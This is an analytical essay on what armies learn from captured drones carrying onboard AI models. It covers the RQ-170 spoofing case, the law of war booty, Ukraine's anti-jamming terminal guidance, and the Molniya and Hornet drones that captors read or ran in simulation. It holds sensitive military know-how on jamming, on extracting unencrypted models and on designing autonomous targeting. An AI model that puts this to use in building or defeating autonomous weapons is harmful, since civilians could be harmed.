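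Iran then changed its account. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that specialists had fed the drone false satellite-navigation signals, a technique called spoofing, so that it landed in Iran while its instruments placed it at its base in Afghanistan. They would not have needed to break its encrypted control link. AVweb's *Iran* noted at the time that experts seemed to find the story plausible. According to NDTV's *The Beast Of Kandahar*, the United States blamed a malfunction. The drone's good condition counts against Iran's first claim, that it shot the drone down, but doesn't settle whether spoofing or a malfunction brought it down. The cause matters little to what Iran could learn, since either way it had a nearly whole drone to examine.

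Iranian officials said that they would reverse engineer the RQ-170, and Iranian media later presented several drones as based on it, including the Shahed-171 Simorgh and the Saegheh. The officials claimed that the Saegheh could hit four targets with precision-guided bombs. For years outsiders had little evidence beyond Iranian pictures. StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2018) says that it had been unclear whether such drones existed except as mock-ups and altered photographs.

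Better evidence came on 10 February 2018, when an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had flown from a base in Syria. Israel released video of the hit and displayed the wreckage. An Israeli military spokesman and a member of the security cabinet called the drone a copy of the RQ-170 (Morris and Eglash, 2018). A senior air force officer told journalists the same, according to OODA Loop's *Israel Air Force says seized Iranian drone is a knockoff* (2018). More recently, US Central Command published footage of its forces destroying a Shahed-171, according to UNN's *US destroyed Iranian Shahed-171 created after capture of secret RQ-170 drone*.

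These reports make it very likely that Iran built working drones modelled on the Sentinel, but they don't establish how much of the original it reproduced. Shape is the easiest thing to copy from an aircraft, and a similar outline doesn't prove that the sensors, software or radar-absorbing materials are similar. Israeli officials had a political interest in drawing attention to Iranian weapons, but they also had the wreckage and little reason to overstate the skill of Iran's engineers. About six years passed between the capture and the flight into Israel. The United States has said little publicly about what it changed in its remaining Sentinels, so the case offers no good evidence about that.

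### Copying, countering and replacing

The Soviets took two years to copy a missile and almost three to copy a bomber, and Iran may have taken longer to copy a drone. Countering a weapon can be much quicker because it requires only knowledge of the weapon's limits. The Americans had a useful list of the MiG-25's limits in less than three weeks.

The Americans also studied a MiG-21 that an Iraqi captain had flown to Israel in 1966. Israel let them fly it in Nevada, where they identified significant aerodynamic limitations, according to Richelson. From the 1970s American pilots trained against MiGs that the air force had secretly obtained. Merrill McPeak, a former head of the air force, recalled that a MiG's first turn was startlingly tight, but that if a pilot survived it and then climbed, the MiG would quickly run out of energy. This advice takes a minute to explain, and any squadron could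 use it without manufacturing anything, for as long as the other side flew the same aircraft.

Copying software takes far less time than copying hardware. Tupolev needed thousands of drawings because he had to make each part again, whereas a captor can duplicate a model file exactly and immediately. The captor may still have to retrain the model and fit it to its own drones, but that is far less work than building a bomber. A drone's owners could therefore face a copy within weeks, rather than the years it took with the B-29.

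The owner also gains, because it can replace a compromised model's weights without new hardware, much as it could replace a compromised codebook. To replace a compromised radar, the Soviets had to design a new one, manufacture it and install it in their interceptors.

However, some of what a captor learns will remain useful after the owner replaces the model's weights. If the camera works poorly at dusk, or the computer is too small to run a network that can recognise a half-hidden vehicle, the enemy can exploit this until the owner changes the hardware. The MiG-25's lack of look-down radar was a limit of this kind. A careful captor will therefore test the whole weapon as well as its model, and an owner who replaces only the model should expect some countermeasures to keep working.

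The old cases also suggest that a copied file may be less useful to its captor in the long run than a copied machine. Boyne thinks the Tu-4's most important effect was to modernise the Soviet aircraft industry, from the design bureaus down to the smallest suppliers. They had to learn how to make every part, and could then use those skills on other aircraft. Sokolovskiy made the same point about the Sidewinder. An army can copy a detector without learning how to train one, so it can use the copy immediately but may be no better at building the next one.

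### The law of captured military property

An army that loses a model to the enemy has little legal ground for complaint. Samuel White, a scholar of military law at UNSW Canberra, explains in the Lieber Institute's *From War Booty to War Learning* (2026) that Article 53 of the Hague Regulations of 1907 recognises the seizure of a state's movable property that can serve military operations. Scholars disagree about whether "war booty" is still a separate doctrine or whether modern law permits seizure as a matter of military necessity, but few dispute that an army may take enemy equipment. It may repair and use a captured tank, or dismantle a radar to see how it works. White sees little reason to treat the software in a captured autonomous weapon differently from the hardware, so in his view the captor may extract the model and reverse engineer it.

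These rules apply in armed conflict, but several of the famous captures happened between countries that were not at war with each other. The Soviet Union was an ally of the United States when it kept the B-29s, and Japan was at peace with the Soviet Union when Belenko landed. Moscow immediately demanded his aircraft back, but the specialists had taken it apart by the time it was returned. In a cable to the embassy in Tokyo, preserved in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library file, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger pointed out that the Americans had usually examined Soviet and East European aircraft thoroughly before returning them, and had sent some back without many of their components. A duty to return a weapon protects the owner's property but does little to protect its secrets, and it would do even less for a model that the captor has already copied.

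White mainly argues that this gap between property and knowledge matters more for AI than for earlier weapons. A repaired tank is still recognisably the same tank, but a captor can retrain a model on new data and put it into a quite different weapon, so the model's military value may increase after capture. He describes the weights as a record of years of observations and training, and compares capturing them to "acquiring institutional experience". He thinks the existing rules are broad enough to allow most of this, but that lawyers need to think of capture as a transfer of learning as well as of ownership.

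The comparison with institutional experience is only partly right. The weights give a captor the results of the developers' work to build on, but not their reasons, failed attempts or data collection methods, which are a large part of what an experienced institution knows. White adds the qualification that if a weapon relies on remote servers, the captured part may hold only a fraction of the system's capability, while a raid on the servers could yield many models without any weapon being captured. Capturing a drone with an onboard model, however, yields its whole target detector.

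White also asks whether a captor that substantially retrains a model must review it as a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. White leaves the question open, but observes that the original owner's assessment may be of little use once the model has been retrained on different data or moved to a different setting.

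There is a strong case for a new review because retraining can change which objects a detector selects and which others it mistakes for them. A reviewer most needs to know this about a weapon that chooses its own targets. The captor is also unlikely to have the owner's assessment, or the test records and training data behind it. Its lawyers would have to rely on tests by their own engineers, who didn't build the model from scratch. Where the legal duty applies, it would therefore delay the use of a copied model in a weapon. It would delay countermeasures much less, because the captor can develop them without fielding the model.

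## Why models are carried on board despite the risk of capture

Both sides in the war in Ukraine now put models on attack drones, despite the risk of capture, because the link between drone and pilot tends to fail in the last seconds of an attack. An army can keep a model out of enemy hands by leaving it off the weapon. In the first years of the war most attack drones flew without one, and an enemy who picked up the wreckage got only a frame, a camera and a radio.

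### How jamming moves the model onto the drone

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small quadcopter whose pilot wears goggles that show the video from its camera. The pilot's commands and the video both travel by radio. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise on the same frequencies, and a drone that gets no commands usually crashes.

The radio link between pilot and drone is weakest near the target. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months with a Ukrainian attack-drone team whose pilots often sat up to 10 kilometres from the target. When a drone dropped close to the ground, hills and buildings began to block its signal. The Russians also concentrate jammers near the target. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from the Washington research institute CSIS,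 describes portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cross 300 metres, which is when the pilot most needs to steer it.

With an onboard model, the pilot can mark the target from outside the jammed area and let the drone's computer fly the rest of the way. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on a warehouse near the village of Borysivka, where Russian jammers had already stopped two piloted drones. The third, an American-backed Bumblebee with onboard guidance, lost its signal during the dive but kept going and hit the warehouse wall. In footage of another attack, in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, the signal drops out several times, a message says the drone is awaiting confirmation of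 its target, and the drone locks on about six seconds later.

The drone then ends its flight among enemy soldiers with the model aboard. If the warhead explodes properly, it leaves them little to study, but in about 10 per cent of Jajcay's sorties the drone hit its target and the warhead failed to go off. Other drones hit trees or run out of battery. The New York Times reports that Russian specialists have taken apart a damaged Bumblebee, and Militarnyi's *American Hornet* reports that they have collected the remains of many Hornets, a longer-ranged drone from the same group.

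The New York Times reports that one Ukrainian company, NORDA Dynamics, had supplied frontline units with more than 50,000 guidance modules by the end of 2025. If each module flew once and a quarter missed, the Russians would have 12,500 failed drones to look for. At the rate assumed earlier, one readable model per 1,000 losses, they could expect to recover about a dozen readable models.

### Three jobs for an onboard model

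The risk depends on what the army uses the model for. Terminal guidance, which steers the drone to a target that a human has chosen, can work with very little stored data. A basic tracker stores the patch of image around the pilot's mark, looks for the best match in each new frame and steers towards it, without identifying what the target is. According to CSIS, the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law adds a neural network that keeps redrawing the target's outline while one algorithm tracks the target and another flies the drone. Some systems also recognise types of vehicle. A Ukrainian pilot told the Reuters reporters Pavlov and Hunder in November 2025 that his system had a "memory bank" trained on objects such as motorcycles and cars, which let it correct his aim from two or three kilometres away.

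To navigate without satellites, a long-range drone can compare what its camera sees with satellite pictures and terrain data in its memory. Trench Art's *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (2026) describes this terrain matching as a backup for when the drone loses its operator. The matching software is old technology and would reveal little to a captor, but the stored route may reveal much more. CSIS reports that a long-range flight path usually has over 1,000 waypoints, which planners choose, often with intelligence from allies, to avoid Russian air defences. A captor who reads the route file learns where the planners thought the gaps in those defences were. Instead of matching terrain, the drone can estimate its movement from how the ground shifts between camera frames. This requires no stored map, but small errors add up over a long flight.

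A drone that selects its own targets needs a detector with a list of things to look for and a rule for choosing among them. According to CSIS, the Ukrainian kit ZIR can identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air-defence systems, armoured vehicles and tanks. Of the three, a detector like this gives a captor the most to copy and infer. Pavlov and Hunder report Ukraine's position that a human must make any decision to strike. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) describes an attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 in which a Russian drone without a link to its operator chose its own targets and killed three civilians. Dubow thinks it may be the first Russian case of its kind.

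Apart from any ethical benefit, having a human pilot choose the target keeps the knowledge of what is worth hitting off the drone, much as Kerckhoffs's officers kept the cipher key in their heads.

### How much terminal guidance improves the hit rate

According to the best-known estimate, from CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent, so that one or two drones can achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. The figures come from interviews, and CSIS says people from several military organisations and companies agreed on them, though some of those companies sell guidance systems. Success is also loosely defined as arriving within a "reasonable radius", which probably means hitting the tank but not necessarily where its armour is thin.

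The 80 per cent figure predates most of these drones. In 2024 a Ukrainian official predicted that AI-operated FPVs would reach that hit rate, in a Reuters report carried by The Christian Science Monitor. He said most units at the time hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 per cent. The benefit therefore depends heavily on who would otherwise be flying. Reaching 80 per cent would multiply the hits of a novice who succeeds 10 per cent of the time by eight, but only double those of a pilot who already succeeds 40 per cent of the time.

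Jajcay's records allow a rough check of CSIS's estimate. His team hit the intended target in 43 per cent of sorties and lost 31 per cent to enemy jamming. Of the sorties not lost to jamming, 62 per cent succeeded (43 out of 69). If terminal guidance had made the jamming harmless, and the rescued drones had done as well as the rest, the team would have hit its target in 62 per cent of all sorties, an improvement of nearly half. This is far below CSIS's estimate, but it leaves out the missions that the team refused. Counting those, the team's success rate was only 20 to 30 per cent. Interference was one of the reasons for refusing missions, so guidance would have made some of them possible.

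Some users were unimpressed. The commander of a National Guard drone unit said that his few tests were inconclusive, that the target had to stand out clearly from its background, and that a skilled pilot with good equipment could also reach 80 per cent (*Forbes*, cited in Euromaidan Press). Technicians who spoke to The New York Times in 2025 called AI-enhanced weapons brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. The claim that Bumblebees score direct hits more than 70 per cent of the time comes from a sales pamphlet (DroneXL, 2026).

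The speed of adoption is better evidence than any of these percentages. In 2024 AI-guided drones made up about 0.5 per cent of Ukraine's purchases, according to Breaking Defense (2025). *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI guidance spread widely to FPVs in 2025 and to mid-range strike drones in 2026, and that it has largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay described. Most Ukrainian strikes with the Hornet have used it, according to Janes. Units under daily attack probably wouldn't keep using it if it didn't help. But none of these accounts includes a comparison of the same crews attacking the same targets with and without the guidance, so the gain could be anywhere from 50 per cent more hits to several times as many.

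Guidance also doesn't help a drone that the enemy shoots down on the way to its target. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* takes its estimate from the British research institute RUSI. When a long-range drone falls short, its model comes down with it before it could be used.

Better guidance reduces the number of short-range drones that fail. At a success rate of 15 per cent, nearly six drones fail for each hit, and at 75 per cent, one fails for every three hits. The enemy therefore finds fewer wrecks, though each is more worth examining.

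### The alternatives and what they expose

A better radio is the most obvious alternative to an onboard model. In 2023 Ukrainian FPV drones worked mainly in two frequency bands, but they have since spread across about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army. Many have also moved from analogue video to digital links that hop between frequencies, and neither side has enough jammers to cover the whole range. An enemy who captures a radio drone can learn which frequencies it used, but the side that lost it can change them. Analogue video reveals more during flight than after capture, because anyone with a receiver on the right frequency can watch the picture and work out where the drone is heading.

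Fibre-optic cable is a more serious alternative to carrying a model on board. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it, and jammers cannot interfere with the signal inside. Molloy gives a typical range of 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, with later reports of 40 to 50. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones have grown from about a fifth to 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard. So at least one large force has dealt with jamming mostly without relying on terminal guidance.

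Fibre also lets the army keep a sophisticated model at the pilot's end of the cable, where a computer could receive the video, recognise targets and send back steering commands. The enemy could not obtain the model by collecting drones from the battlefield and would have to overrun the crew to get it.

The cable has its own drawbacks. It snags on trees, and Jajcay notes that the drone can't easily circle a target or double back. In the woods of Kursk, Russian fibre-optic drones had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns, according to one of Molloy's interviewees. Fibre, which both armies buy mostly from China, has also become expensive. A 50-kilometre spool that used to cost around $300 now costs around $2,500, while a whole radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone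 war against Russia*. The Fourth Law's guidance module costs $50 to $100, which makes it very attractive by comparison, even if the enemy eventually reads the model on it.

Satellite links reach much further. A military analyst told the Kyiv Independent that Starlink, the American satellite internet service, is cheap, fast and almost impossible to jam. With such a link, a drone's model can stay at headquarters. An enemy who captures the drone gets only a terminal, which the network's operator can disconnect. But the operator can also disconnect the whole army, which is a risk for any army that relies on a foreign company's satellites instead of onboard models. Russian forces lost almost all their access to Starlink, and they have no comparable system of their own.

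The work can also be divided between drone and server, but the division has to allow for jamming. CSIS reports that Ukraine's defence ministry already runs recognition software on live drone footage at the receiving end. Sending every frame of the final dive to a server would again leave the drone vulnerable to jamming, which onboard guidance was meant to prevent. The server can instead do the harder work of finding and identifying the vehicle earlier, while the link still works. The drone then needs only the marked target and software to track it.

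Two aircraft can divide the work in the same way. CSIS describes German-made Vector reconnaissance drones that find targets and pass their positions to heavier strike drones. If only the reconnaissance drone carries the recognition model, the model is on an aircraft meant to return. The enemy still shoots down some of these drones, but the army no longer routinely sends the model on one-way flights.

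### Carrying the least capable model that suffices

Besides open design, Saltzer and Schroeder proposed the principle of least privilege, which says that each program should have only the access it needs for its job. The equivalent for weapons is to load the least capable model that can do the mission. A tracker without a target list is hardly worth copying and reveals nothing about the intelligence its owner has gathered. The enemy can still learn what makes the tracker lose its target, but that is less useful to them than a full detector.

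Small models can be better as well as safer. According to CSIS, Ukraine's defence ministry found that several specialised models, each for a particular kind of footage, were much more accurate than one comprehensive model. The specialised models also run on cheap chips, and engineers can retrain them quickly. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* describes The Fourth Law's module as guiding only the last 400 to 500 metres, with a separate neural-network mode for armoured targets. A unit that never meets armour could, in principle, fly its drones without that network.

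The main drawback of carrying a simpler or narrower model is that the weapon is less flexible. If smoke or trees hide a target vehicle, a simple tracker may have nothing to match when the view clears, whereas a detector can look for the vehicle again. A drone that can recognise only tanks is also little use against a convoy of fuel trucks. Supply becomes harder because each crew has to receive the right model, and engineers have to test each version.

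How much capability a drone's model needs depends partly on the range of the enemy's jamming. If a jammer reaches 300 metres, a tracker that works from 400 metres is enough. If the enemy extends the jamming to 1,500 metres, the drone has to take over much earlier. The range of NORDA's software grew from 400 metres in its early versions to 2,000 metres by the summer of 2025, according to The New York Times. At 60 kilometres an hour, that lengthens the unaided flight from 24 seconds to two minutes, which gives a target such as a truck much more time to manoeuvre. Stronger jamming therefore pushes designers towards models that can interpret more of the scene, and these reveal more to the enemy if captured.

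Designers should also be careful about which categories they remove. ZIR's list includes civilian cars and minivans, and a detector never trained on minivans may be more likely to mistake one for a military truck. Engineers could train the network on both and program it to report only the trucks. This would hide the civilian categories from the user but not from a captor, because the weights would still contain what the network had learned about them. Where a detector chooses targets without a human, identifying civilians accurately should take priority over keeping the model small.

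### A commodity detector and a secret one

Whether to carry the model at all comes down to a comparison of gains and losses. Let g be the increase in the chance of success that the model gives each sortie, V the value of a success, c the chance that a sortie leaves the enemy a readable model, and L the damage from the first such capture. Over N sorties the army gains NgV and can expect to lose

L(1 − (1 − c)ᴺ).

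When N is small, this loss is close to NcL, so carrying the model is worthwhile if gV is greater than cL. As N becomes very large, the loss levels off at L while the gain keeps growing. The formula somewhat overstates the benefit of carrying the model, because g will shrink once the enemy has found a countermeasure.

An army should carry the model on a cheap FPV drone if anyone could train the detector, and should expect to lose it. Ukrainian practice is close to this case. CSIS reports that developers often start from open-source vision software and use pictures from social media, and ZIR's model was trained on open-source data. The enemy gains almost nothing by copying such a detector and learns nothing surprising from its target list. The enemy could still use it to develop a countermeasure, but if a human still picks the target, even a perfect countermeasure only reduces g to zero. The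 army would then be back to ordinary piloted drones and would have wasted up to $100 on each module. With the gain of 19 hits per 100 sorties from the calculation on Jajcay's figures, 10,000 sorties before that point would have brought 1,900 extra hits.

This conclusion could be wrong for three reasons. First, the army needs skilled pilots to fall back on, but terminal guidance is attractive partly because it cuts training to between half an hour and a day, according to CSIS. An army that has stopped training skilled pilots could lose much more than g. Second, if the drone selects its own targets, a countermeasure might send it to a decoy or a civilian vehicle rather than just make it miss. Third, the detector may be less ordinary than it looks. Ukraine's defence ministry lets approved companies train models on parts of its military dataset inside a protected environment, so that the footage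 never leaves. But the trained weights leave on drones, so an enemy who recovers a drone could gain some of the value of that footage.

The opposite case is an expensive aircraft with a detector built from years of secret data. Because it flies rarely, carrying the model is worthwhile if the expected gain per sortie, gV, exceeds the expected damage from capture, cL. Suppose the model adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success. If one sortie in 1,000 ends with a readable capture, the army should carry the model unless losing it would do more damage than 200 successful missions are worth. If the chance is one in 20, as it might be for an aircraft that tends to come down whole, as the RQ-170 did, the limit falls to four missions. Nobody can measure L well enough to settle a close decision this way, but the comparison shows that the chance of a readable capture matters as much as the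 value of the model. For a small fleet, the army can do more to change that chance than to change the model's value.

An army can also keep most of the secret off the aircraft. Engineers can use the large model to train a small one that recognises only the two or three targets of the next mission, and planners can load only the strip of map along the route. A captor then gets only the intelligence behind one flight, much of which will soon be out of date. But such aircraft are most valuable on missions where nobody can predict what they will find, far beyond the reach of any cable and perhaps under orders not to transmit. A narrow model may be useless there. The army then has to choose between carrying the full model on the few flights that justify the risk and sending a less capable aircraft whose loss it can accept.

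## AI-enabled drones captured in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have each recovered AI-enabled weapons that the other side lost, and each has published some of what it found. Ukrainian officials say they read the contents of a computer from a Russian Molniya drone. A Russian designer says his engineers made the guidance system of an American-made Hornet fly simulated missions. These cases are good evidence that enemies capture onboard models and can sometimes read them, but much weaker evidence that reading a model helps, because neither side has publicly shown a countermeasure that came from doing so.

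### Five stages from wreck to countermeasure

A headline about a "hacked" drone can mean anything from a photograph of a chip to a full working copy of the software. To compare the cases, it helps to separate five things that a captor can achieve:

1. Hardware identified: the captor knows which computer the weapon carried, and so roughly how large a model it could run.
2. Files read: the captor has read stored data, such as maps, program code, a list of target types or the weights.
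3. Model run: the captor can give the model pictures and see what it detects.
4. Weakness found: the captor knows of a disguise, decoy or situation that makes the model fail.
5. Countermeasure fielded: soldiers at the front use that knowledge.

A captor can skip a stage, for instance by running the model on a working computer whose files stay locked. Soldiers can also try painting stripes on their trucks without having seen the model, so a new disguise at the front doesn't prove that a capture led to it. The five stages measure progress towards countering a weapon. Copying and disclosure don't require all five, because a captor can do both after reading all the files.

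### The Molniya modules from Zaporizhzhia

The drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing type that Russia builds in large numbers. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that it flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas to receive an operator's commands. Ukrainian investigators believe that operators sent the drone towards a gas station and that its software then chose the exact target, probably the propane tanks. According to DroneXL, the drone failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there.

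DroneXL points out that a missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone chooses its own targets, since it could be flying to preset coordinates. It adds that a chip on a board proves only that the hardware was there. The contents of the computer are better evidence. Ukrainian officials said that the Jetson Orin module was not encrypted and that experts could view the terrain images on it, which the drone could use to stay on course. They also examined code that they said showed what kinds of objects the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

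Published accounts disagree about which wreck this module came from. Meduza attributes it to "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", which could mean the one that killed the three civilians. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) says the readable code was in that drone's wreckage. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says experts found the modules in "other Russian drones". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says modules from the 6 July attack and from intact test drones were all unencrypted. All four accounts rely on the same New York Times article, so they can't confirm one another.

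Some of the AI-equipped Molniyas failed to explode and stayed largely intact. Meduza reports that officials showed the newspaper's reporters the wreckage of two such drones, and that the reporters photographed the module in each. The article has no picture of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The safest conclusion is that Ukraine has read at least one module from a Molniya used against Zaporizhzhia, which may or may not have been the drone that killed them.

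Whether any of the readable modules came from the fatal drone matters a great deal to the families and to any war crimes investigator. It also matters to designers who want to know how often a model can be recovered from a lost drone. The fatal drone exploded, so if its memory was still readable, designers can't rely on the warhead to destroy the model. If the readable modules all came from duds, the warhead may be fairly good protection whenever it works.

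The computer's identity is well established. In July, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip the Molniya carried. The Insider reports that The New York Times later sent its photographs to Nvidia, which confirmed that they showed a Jetson Orin. Nvidia had no reason to want its product in that wreck, so its confirmation is more convincing than another Ukrainian statement would have been. The only evidence for the module's contents is the word of Ukrainian officials, although their account is specific and fits how the drones behaved.

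None of these accounts mentions anyone running the model. The list of object types may have been in a separate file, so the experts could have read it without copying the weights. But an onboard model's weights must be stored somewhere on the drone, and an unprotected computer leaves them open to copying. The board costs a few hundred dollars, so Ukraine could easily buy another to test the model on. It has probably done more with the model than its officials told reporters.

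The disclosure seems to have been modest. DroneXL reports that Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told The New York Times that the Russians had trained the weapon in simulation. If so, its training pictures would reveal little about Russia's intelligence sources. The list of targets also revealed little, because people in Zaporizhzhia could already see what Russia was attacking. The city's acting mayor counted 54 drone strikes on gas stations in the 24 days to 27 July. The list would have been more valuable if it had included something Russia had not yet attacked, because Ukraine could then have moved air defences there without needing to fool the model.

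The earlier estimate of one readable model per 1,000 losses assumed that the enemy could read only a tenth of the computers that survived. Encryption is normally a choice for a whole production batch, so if one Molniya lacks it, the others from that batch probably do too. Without encryption, the chance rises to one in 100 per loss, and the enemy is more likely than not to have a readable model by the 69th loss instead of the 693rd. Russia can reverse this by encrypting the next batch, and it has good reason to now that Ukrainian officials have told a newspaper what they read.

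Russia may be changing the model anyway. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, thinks the Russians are using the attacks to find and correct the system's mistakes. The crash into the apartment building was one such mistake, which Ukrainians could discover from the crash site without opening the computer. Knowing about it gives them no usable defence, because people live in the building.

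### The V2U and the S-71M

Ukrainian military intelligence had already found the same family of computers in Russian weapons. In June 2025 it published an examination of the V2U attack drone, which carried a Jetson Orin on a Chinese carrier board. According to DroneXL, the V2U navigates by matching terrain when jammers block satellite signals. Investigators have also linked the module to the MS001, a variant of the Shahed attack drone.

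On 12 August 2026 the agency reported that an S-71M Monochrome, a new missile that Russia launches from aircraft, contained a Jetson Orin computer. BlackSeaNews' *Мини-компьютер Nvidia обнаружили в самонаводящихся российских дронах* (2026) describes the S-71M as a cross between a cruise missile and an attack drone, able to circle over an area and use AI to pick out targets. The computer may serve that purpose, but the published find shows only that the missile had one. According to The Insider, the computer's markings give a production date of March 2025. It was therefore made, installed in a Russian missile and examined in Ukraine within about 17 months.

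DroneXL considers the Molniya different from these earlier finds because its code is readable. Public evidence establishes what hardware the V2U and the S-71M use, but their target-recognition software has to be inferred. Russia's repeated use of the same board still helps whoever captures its weapons, because examiners who have learned how the computer works from a V2U don't have to start again with a Molniya or an S-71M.

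The Molniya and the V2U may have related neural networks as well as the same board. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, reported on 3 July that a Molniya with a camera, a computer and no control antenna had struck a Ukrainian facility. He wrote that Russia was using the V2U to train its neural network. If the Molniya's network was developed from the V2U's, the two probably share some weaknesses, and Ukraine could learn about both by testing either. Only a comparison of files from the two drones could confirm that the networks are related.

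### The Hornet in Russian hands

Ukraine uses the Hornet, a strike drone made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, against Russian supply routes. In May 2026 Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reported, citing the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, that Russian forces had captured a Hornet and taken it apart but did not have the software that makes it work. Later accounts of what Russia has learned come from Russian media, much of it owned or funded by the state.

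In July these media described the Hornet with alarm. *Военкор Стешин назвал автономные дроны с ИИ Hornet "оружием Судного дня"* (Мамаев, 2026), on the state broadcaster's site Vesti, reported that the war correspondent Dmitry Steshin had called it a doomsday weapon that chooses its own targets, needs no satellite signals and doesn't react to electronic warfare. Four days later RuNews24.ru's *Вскрытие «Хорнета» шокировало* (2026) reported that Russian specialists had brought one down undamaged using electronic warfare. The cruelty of its algorithms supposedly dismayed the engineers who opened it.

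The two reports are hard to reconcile. If Steshin was right, jamming should not have brought the drone down. An intact Hornet is quite believable without jamming, because drones sometimes land softly after a fault and warheads sometimes fail. An engineer could not read "cruelty" in a file, though, and the report is poor evidence that anyone had reached the software by then.

In October Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at the Centre for Integrated Unmanned Solutions, a Russian drone developer, gave a much more sober description. He told the state news agency RIA Novosti that the Hornet uses preset algorithms for navigation and recognition rather than "smart AI", as Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) reports. In his account, the drone has data on its starting point, direction and flight distance. It flies to a road, turns along it because the route is already in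 its map, and switches on a recognition system that looks for the object types in its database.

Kuzyakin's description is plausible, but it doesn't show that the Hornet lacks AI. A neural network with fixed weights and a fixed list of targets is also a preset algorithm once it is on the drone. Janes says the Hornet has an AI-enabled optical system that detects, tracks and engages targets autonomously, and a detector that searches a road for listed objects could fit both descriptions. Kuzyakin was rejecting the idea of a machine that reasons about its mission, which a target detector doesn't need to do. Someone could also have worked out much of what he described by watching Hornets fly along roads, so his October remarks don't show that his engineers had read any files.

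On 6 December Kuzyakin told TASS, another state news agency, that his engineers had opened the Hornet's "brains" and seen how they work. *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* (Миронов, 2026) reports that he described a "cybernetic sleep" in which the drone flew simulated missions and found and destroyed targets until the engineers fully understood how it worked. He said this gave them access to protocols and data libraries that the Ukrainian army used.

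If this is true, Russia has run the model and can test it as often as it likes. The claim is technically believable, because Russian specialists had the remains of many Hornets and more than six months to study them after Euromaidan Press reported the capture. But Kuzyakin develops competing drones and benefits from appearing to have mastered this one. The published accounts of his statement contain nothing the drone's maker could check, such as a software version, a list of target types or an image marked with the model's detections. Neither Миронов nor Life.ru's *Сон разума* (2026), which covers the same statement and discloses funding from a Russian ministry, includes a reply from Ukraine or from Perennial Autonomy.

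"Fully understood" is also doubtful, even if the rest is accurate. The model may respond differently to simulated roads and trucks than to real ones seen through a dirty lens at dusk. Engineers can learn what the model is supposed to do by watching it complete simulated missions, but they would have to vary the targets systematically and check the results on real vehicles to learn when it fails.

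Kuzyakin seems at least as interested in copying the drones as in countering them. According to Life.ru, he called studying foreign technology an important part of developing highly autonomous Russian drones, and said his engineers were interested in both the mistakes and the achievements of the Americans. Lenta.ru's *В России высказались о копировании технологий США* (2026) reports that Yuri Knutov, a Russian military analyst, said the same day that the hack would let Russia copy American technology. The navigation software may be the best thing to copy, because it works the same way regardless of whose vehicles the drone is targeting. A detector of Russian vehicles would need retraining to find Ukrainian ones, though perhaps not much, since both armies still use many Soviet-designed vehicles.

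### How far the captors got

| Weapon | Captor | Furthest stage reported | Support beyond the captor's own word |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2U | Ukraine | Hardware identified | None in the accounts above |
| S-71M | Ukraine | Hardware identified | None in the accounts above |
| Molniya | Ukraine | Files read | Nvidia recognised the module in photographs; nothing independent on its contents |
| Hornet | Russia | Model run | Euromaidan Press reported a disassembled drone without its software; nothing independent on later stages |

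No public case has reached the last two stages. Kuzyakin mentioned American mistakes but named none that a truck driver could exploit. The Russian advice that Militarnyi summarises is to stop Hornets with interceptors, either FPV drones or the purpose-built Elka. Nets along the roads don't work, and small arms rarely bring a Hornet down unless they hit the flight controller, warhead or battery. All of this would be the same if a human were flying the aircraft.

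The lack of public cases is weak evidence that nobody has found a weakness, because both sides have reasons to publicise what they find inside captured drones but hide any way they discover to fool the models. When Ukraine identifies a Western chip, it can press for tighter export controls, and its intelligence agency keeps a public database of such parts called War & Sanctions. A Russian designer who says he has opened an American drone gains prestige and risks little. But an army that has found a disguise that works would be foolish to announce it, since the other side could retrain its model. The American air force kept quiet about its captured MiGs for the same reason.

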